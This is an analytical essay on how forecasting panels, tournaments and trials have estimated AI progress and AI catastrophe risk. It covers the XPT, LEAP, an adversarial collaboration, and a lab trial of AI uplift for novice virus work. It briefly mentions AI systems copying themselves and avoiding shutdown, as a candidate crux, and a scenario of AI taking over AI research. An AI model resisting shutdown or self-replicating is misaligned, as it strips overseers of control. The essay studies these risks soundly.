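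Panellists also disagreed about whether to count all harm or only what AI adds. One pointed out that if a million software engineers each earning $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would reach the catastrophic level even in a future that was good overall. Another asked whether to judge a biased medical formula against a perfect test or against the test patients would otherwise have got. A reader of Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI.

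Panellists were still raising these questions in comments from the second and third rounds, although repeated rounds are supposed to clear up this kind of confusion. By then, the organisers could no longer change the scale without making the rounds impossible to compare. A pilot with six experts had revealed one problem, that AI-related losses might already have passed the catastrophic threshold of $10 billion. The organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion, but this left no category for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

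It is also hard to know what the separate estimates add up to. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts thought a catastrophe likely. They didn't ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the other catastrophes could happen only alongside the most probable one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The published figures are also compatible with any higher value. Asking for this chance would have tested whether the experts' answers were consistent.

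In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, is worded less carefully. It states in a headline that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability" of catastrophe, and argues that such a probability would be intolerable under most risk management frameworks. That argument works only if 10% is roughly the right frequency, and according to the footnote, readers shouldn't assume that it is.

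### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows more clearly whether participants changed their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In the first of its four stages, participants forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that, mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts.

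The Institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. Unlike members of an ordinary Delphi panel, participants therefore had a financial reason to argue well and to understand those they disagreed with.

The table shows the median forecasts. For the last two rows, the experts are specialists in AI and in nuclear war respectively.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
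|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, so if either estimate is about right, the other is off by a factor of nearly eight. Four stages of discussion didn't show which estimate was more accurate.

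The Institute notes that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratio between their extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the dispute about AI therefore seems to be a more general disagreement about how easily humanity could die out, which arguing about AI wouldn't settle.

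Much of the discussion in the tournament seems to have been poor, which makes it weaker evidence that people can't persuade one another. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details of the question. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes often looked hasty. Another participant wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

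The dropouts also make the gap harder to interpret. If the experts who stayed were the ones most worried about extinction, their median estimate would have remained high whether or not the opposing arguments were good.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Institute's next project dealt with many of these problems. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran what they called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

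Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. They were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion can't account for all of this small movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They would presumably have heard about that without the project. The organisers had also picked people for their extreme views, and groups chosen that way often give less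 extreme answers when asked again.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone didn't explain their disagreement. They also agreed about a good deal. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

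These dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The two sides had eight weeks to resolve this disagreement, which is another example of the reference-class problem. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, so a longer and more careful argument might have made them more doubtful.

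### Looking for a question that would settle it

Much of the project went into finding "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. The best one was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

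To see why that is disappointing, go back to the two invented forecasters at 3% and 0.38%, who gave a 20% and a 2% chance of an attack on a power grid and would say 5% and 4% after one. What they should say if there is no attack follows from these numbers, because a forecaster's two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, have to average out to the present estimate. For the first forecaster that gives

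(3 − 0.2 × 5) / 0.8 = 2.5%,

and the same calculation gives 0.31% for the second. Their gap is 2.62 points now. It would be 1 point after an attack and 2.19 points without one, so it would shrink by at least 16% either way. After two months of searching, the real participants found nothing nearly as good.

The calculation also shows that a good crux is a question about the near future on which the forecasters disagree, because the expected narrowing comes from that disagreement. If both forecasters had given the attack the same chance, neither could expect the average gap to change, because each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that most of the dispute about 2100 didn't come from the pre-2030 events they examined.

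Both groups would change their estimates a lot if their own peers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely reason is that people would infer that their peers had seen surprising new evidence. That inference is reasonable for each person, but it means that one member's mistake could shift a whole group. A panel's anonymity doesn't remove this influence, because a panellist might ignore the median of 272 strangers and still follow five colleagues whose judgment they trust.

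### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The fourth exercise was the only one in which an experiment's result arrived before the panellists answered again. The nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models available in mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

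There were good reasons to expect AI to help. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability in a laboratory.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts of 77 forecasters for how many novices would complete all three tasks.

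| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. All three groups expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference. The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial is good evidence against a 27% success rate but can't rule out a modest benefit.

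The virologists were more wrong about novices than about AI. Their median for the internet-only group was more than four times too high, while the gap between their two medians was only slightly larger than the superforecasters'. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is to learn. The trial's organisers seem to have underestimated the difficulty too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the tasks proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested.

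This is weak evidence in favour of superforecasters. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant at the 5% level. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the ranking stayed the same slightly more than three-quarters of the time. The two outcomes also shared a cause, because hard tasks would lower the success rate with or without AI. So the panel effectively faced only one surprise, which is far too little to measure anyone's calibration.

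### Evidence or exposure

The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a notably narrower range.

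Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial result and the other forecasts together produced the greater consensus. Everybody saw both, so their survey can't separate the two effects directly, but the direction of the changes gives a clue. If people had only been drifting towards the median, about as many should have moved up as down. If they were responding to the trial, most should have moved down, because AI had turned out to be less useful than they expected. The split was 26 down to 9 up, which favours the second explanation. If both directions were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

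Evidence could also have narrowed the range without any herding. People who gave high estimates because they thought AI would make novices dangerous now had a reason to lower them. The range would then shrink from the top, because people who had never believed that had no reason to change their estimates.

The nine people who raised their forecasts are harder to explain this way. If they began well below the median, they most likely moved up because they saw the other forecasts, but Parry and colleagues don't say where the nine started. They may also have read worrying news about AI during the three months. To separate these causes, organisers could randomly divide a panel into four groups and show one the result, one the other forecasts, one both and one neither. The last group would show how much people change their forecasts in three months without seeing either. With only 65 people, though,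 each group would have about 16 members, too few to detect a change as small as the one from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That change is about as small as this panel could measure. The post gives the median from the first survey as 0.3% in the text and 0.2% in a chart, and attributes the difference to which forecasters each figure includes. Dropout could therefore shift the median about as much as the evidence did.

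The panel's forecasts for a repeat of the trial show more clearly how convergence can mislead. The middle half of the panel predicted that between 6% and 7.5% of novices would succeed with the AI models of 2026. Yet in a trial of this size, a true success rate of 7% could easily produce a result from about 1% to 13%, and newer models might change the true rate. The forecasters had been off by 22 percentage points the first time, and their answers now clustered just above the number they had been shown. Each forecaster may have been very unsure, but a reader who saw only the 6% to 7.5% range would think the result of the next trial was almost settled.

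### Why one panel moved and the others hardly did

The size of the initial disagreement doesn't explain the difference. In the first survey about outbreaks, a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a ratio of 200. The outbreak panel's range later narrowed substantially. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration began with medians that differed by a factor of 250 and remained far apart.

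New facts are a better explanation. They were also the most useful feedback in RAND's 1970 experiment. Of the four panels, only the biology panel had organisers with a new experimental result to share. In the adversarial collaboration, half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates did so in response to events. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them more than theoretical arguments.

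The exercises differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible reading of four cases. The biology forecasters were making forecasts for a single year, 2028, and the organisers hadn't divided them into opposing sides. Most of them had probably never defended a figure for that year in public. Many people who work on AI risk have been defending an estimate of extinction risk for years, and they may have more to lose by changing it.

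Even good evidence about the present may be of little use in predicting a distant catastrophe. The trial showed that the typical forecaster had badly overestimated how much AI would help novices, but the median outbreak estimate fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. Perhaps that was the right response, since novices with AI are only one of many possible causes of an outbreak. The forecasters who had predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak estimate of 0.18% before they knew the result, not very different from everyone else's 0.3%.

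The choice of panellists affected the published numbers far more than the rounds did. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their panel gave most risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as one million deaths. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different definitions and how much from the choice of participants.

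Everyone in the adversarial collaboration had the same definition. Over eight weeks the worried group's median fell by a fifth, but it still ended at 167 times the sceptics' median. With 11 people in each group, the median of the whole panel lies somewhere in the large gap between the two groups. If the groups' estimates didn't overlap, adding one more worried expert would have moved the panel's median to the lowest estimate in the worried group, and adding one more sceptic would have moved it to the highest estimate among the sceptics.

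## How AI forecasts fared, and whether accuracy carries over to distant questions

An organiser can change a panel's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by a large factor by inviting more superforecasters or more worried experts. Choosing panellists by their forecasting records would be better, and enough AI forecasts have now resolved to start doing so. Most of those forecasts concern test scores and company revenue over one to three years.

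### The first 38 outcomes from the XPT

By late 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered weapons, green technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned in 2022 to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

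| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on all four questions. How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. The experts gave what happened 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65, and someone who initially trusted both groups equally should now be 98% confident that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If we count them as a single result, the ratio is about 2.8 and the confidence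 74%.

On green technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts also expected more change than the superforecasters did on AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate, although the two groups of experts were presumably different people.

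Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

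Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This is good evidence that combining forecasts helps, but not that the tournament's months of discussion did.

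The Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. This is a reason to doubt that short-run scores are a good way to choose a panel on catastrophe. The no-change rule gives human extinction a probability of zero every year, so it will get a perfect score every year until extinction happens. That record wouldn't make it a useful guide to AI risk.

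### What a near-zero correlation can show

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared each group's median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

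This is evidence against a strong link, but a moderate one could have escaped notice. With about 100 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of someone's skill, and noise weakens correlations. The expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score),

where the reliability is how well people's scores on one set of questions would correlate with their scores on another set of the same kind. Suppose it is 0.3. A true correlation of 0.6 between skill and worry would then appear as about 0.33, which a sample of 100 would probably pick up. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.16 and look like nothing.

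The accuracy scores also combine questions on different subjects. Someone who expects technology in general to move fast would have done well on the AI questions and badly on hydrogen, and the two could cancel out. Scoring only the four AI questions would mostly rank people by how fast they had expected AI to improve, because the outcomes share a cause.

The correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates could also be zero even if skill carried over perfectly to distant questions. Suppose the true risk were 1%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The best forecasters would cluster around 1%, while the worst would scatter far above and below it. To detect this pattern, one would have to check whether the best forecasters agreed with each other more than the rest did.

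A strong correlation wouldn't have settled the matter either. It would have shown that people who are good at predicting test scores tend to share a view about 2100. That view would deserve extra trust only if their skill carried over to distant questions, which is the point in question. So the XPT gives organisers no accuracy-based reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI, but it doesn't rule out that a better test could find one.

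### Forecasting 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the year. The 421 respondents were not a typical panel. They came mainly through social media and a newsletter, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%.

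OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so the table gives two starting values for some of the tests.

| At the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
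| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were very close on two tests, a little high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had argued that companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on it because that would invite scrutiny.

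The revenue forecast is more surprising, because the respondents were some of the most bullish people and still guessed about half the true figure. This was partly because their starting value of $4.7 billion was out of date. It included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting value would have given $19.2 billion, which is still much too low, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

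Respondents also gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these medians is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying 50% each time. With only three related questions this is hardly a verdict on the forecasters. A fourth question, about models' ability to persuade people, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

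As in the XPT, the opposing camps were about equally accurate. Here the camps were people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Some of the people most identified with fast timelines did very well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about three years.

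The unusually aggressive *AI 2027* forecast erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. However, its forecast for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low.

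### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panel is closer to the kind that governments consult. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A group of superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

LEAP's experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their median forecast in 2025 was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of his fellow panellists' forecasts. AI passed 40% a year before then. The AI Digest respondents had predicted that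 40% almost exactly, although they had weaker credentials than LEAP's panel and answered about half a year earlier.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record then was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. With more than seven months left in the year, both medians were almost certainly too low.

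Measurements of task length are rough, which limits what anyone can learn from scoring these forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that by December AI would be able to complete 24-hour tasks half the time. A model released within weeks was measured at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval around that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks to test the model on. Measurements this uncertain can't show whether a forecast of 24 hours was right or far off.

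LEAP also shows that the spread of a panel's best guesses understates its uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer accounted for the other 49%. The spread of best guesses alone would therefore be about 0.7 times as wide as the panel's full uncertainty (0.7 is roughly the square root of 0.51).

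Panellists have at least moved in the direction the evidence pointed. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked them to rate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters in the XPT had been less inclined to expect rapid progress, so their larger revision makes sense. By the spring of 2026, their median date for AI handling eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Organisers therefore shouldn't assume that superforecasters will always expect slow progress, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

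Superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitics, have evidently underestimated AI even a year or two ahead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" and writes that the best human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, as have the AI systems that now match or beat them on ordinary questions. Not all the experts he consulted agree that there is a problem. They may have a point, because repeated misses in one direction are weaker evidence of a problem if each year's surprise has the same cause. But forecasters who learn from their mistakes should eventually stop underestimating AI progress.

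### A Millennium Prize Problem, fourteen years early

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). For 2040, the median expert said 60%, a quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

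About a year later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reported that it was the second Millennium problem ever solved. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude announced a proof, 17 million lines of computer code long, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it the next day and found every step valid.

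One outcome can't show that the experts' 60% was wrong, or even that the sceptical quarter of the panel was. A forecaster who gave 81% assigned the result 2.7 times the probability assigned by one who gave 30%. That ratio would move a reader who was undecided between the two from 50% to only 73% in favour of the first.

The speed is harder to reconcile with the panel's other answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the median chance of a breakthrough by 2030 as 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. If the panel thought a breakthrough equally likely at any time before then, 20% implies a chance of only 4–7% in the first year, depending on whether panellists allowed for a waiting period in the rules.

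Other groups expected even slower progress. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently. Alexander reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year.

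These forecasts all concern one event, so they don't add up to a long list of separate failures, and the two solutions came within months of each other from the same kind of AI system. People also tend to collect forecasts after a surprise, so the ones that missed are overrepresented. The AI Digest survey is fairer evidence in this respect because its organisers fixed the questions beforehand and reported every result.

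LEAP's question has not resolved because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must first accept a solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the one problem solved by a human, the Poincaré conjecture, this took seven years. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in that article, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, which will earn him a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 even though AI has already done the mathematics. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the medians. His score for 2027 will therefore reflect careful reading of the rules, while his scores for the later dates will reflect a better view of AI.

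### Underestimating capability and misjudging harm

Todd's list of missed forecasts makes it natural to ask whether forecasters who keep underestimating what AI can do also underestimate its danger. The best evidence comes from biology, where forecasters have predicted both AI's capabilities and its dangers.

The institute's 2025 biorisk panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The organisers then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The median forecast was at least five years too late, on a capability that the panel itself considered important.

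The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the panel's median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists.

Those two figures tell us something about a third. As with the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration, a consistent forecaster's estimates with and without a match have to average out to the overall one:

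0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk without a match),

where q is the chance of a match. The last term can't be negative, so q can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. (Medians from many people don't have to obey this rule exactly.) Once the match had happened, a forecaster who held these views should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later panel gives some reason to doubt that people raise their risk estimates as they said they would once AI passes the test. When the institute asked 77 forecasters a very similar question before the laboratory trial with novices, their median was 0.3%, although AI had already passed. Many of them may never have agreed that the test mattered so much. It may also be easier to say that the risk would be five times higher if AI passed than to give that higher estimate after AI has passed and no epidemic has followed.

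AI didn't significantly help the novices in the trial, which gives some support to those who stayed at 0.3%. Forecasters in this field had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Newer models may help more, but a forecaster who had raised every estimate after the first error would have made the second one worse.

Software shows a similar gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasts of METR's measure can therefore be too low while forecasts of what AI does in an office are too high.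 Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because forecasters badly underestimated it even though it is about as unlike a laboratory test as anything on these surveys.

For catastrophe, it helps to split the estimate in two:

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Scores on benchmark forecasts bear mainly on whether AI will outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field. The two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely disagreed about that (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%). Suppose a catastrophe requires such AI, and recent progress convinced everyone that it was certain to arrive. The sceptics' estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13% (0.12/0.9) and the worried group's from 20% to about 23% (20/0.88), which would leave the dispute as wide as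 before.

Faster progress could still raise the second factor by leaving less time to prepare. Someone who thinks safety research needs thirty years should worry more if powerful AI is five years away than if it is fifty. Sceptics could therefore reasonably revise their estimates after the surprises of 2025 and 2026. But the size of the revision depends on their views about safety research, and the scored forecasts about mathematics did not test those views.

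### From one year to many

AI researchers' forecasts have sometimes held up over longer periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a six-year-old survey in which 352 leading researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. By then, AI had started writing high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or win at the video game Angry Birds.

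Forecasts can do well overall despite large errors on single milestones, since some that came early can offset others that came late. The good overall result shows that the researchers weren't biased in one direction over those six years, which is useful but falls short of calibration. In a later survey, members of the same profession predicted 2054 for a result that arrived in 2026. A fair comparison would use the rest of that survey's questions rather than its most striking miss, but the contrast does show that one good six-year record gives little assurance that later forecasts will be accurate.

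Some forecasting errors grow much larger over long horizons. In the AI Digest survey, a respondent who expected revenue to triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold would have been too low by a factor of 1.6. If the same error continued for five years, the forecast would be too low by a factor of about ten. Nobody expects revenue to keep growing at that rate, but errors build up this way in forecasts of anything that compounds, so a forecaster who is fairly accurate over one year can still be far off over five.

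Timing errors matter less when the deadline is far away. If progress runs at 75% of the speed someone expected, an event forecast for three years' time takes four. The same mistake turns 24 years into 32, so transformative AI expected in 2050 arrives in 2058, but a forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 hardly needs to change. A question about 2100 depends much less on getting the pace right than any of the questions scored so far do.

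Short track records therefore test forecasts of how fast AI advances, where they have shown real differences between groups, far better than they test judgment about what powerful AI would do. An organiser who needs forecasts of AI capabilities for the next two years has good reason to prefer people who did well in 2025, even if they hold alarming or complacent views about the century, but their record is a poor reason to adopt those views.

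The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold distinctive views about existential risk. Superforecasters and experts differ enough on AI capability for the results to be informative. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The two groups will be harder to tell apart on harm, because both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

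## Substitutes for an outcome, and which method suits which AI question

When the XPT's 2030 questions resolve, they won't show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Researchers have tried proxies including other forecasters' answers, smaller, earlier events, the separate steps of an attack, and the opinions of language models.

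### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn more. Organisers can therefore pay forecasters without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that forecasters who expect the other group to research a question carefully will do best by researching it carefully themselves. They show how forecasters could instead settle on a careless answer, using the example of three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once they all give the same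 answer, even 0, nobody gains by changing theirs. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two should do it as well. But this assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, and serious work on the risk of human extinction from AI has not done so.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as the price of oil, for the end of that month. One third could win prizes for accuracy, another third for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. The median forecasts of the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's.

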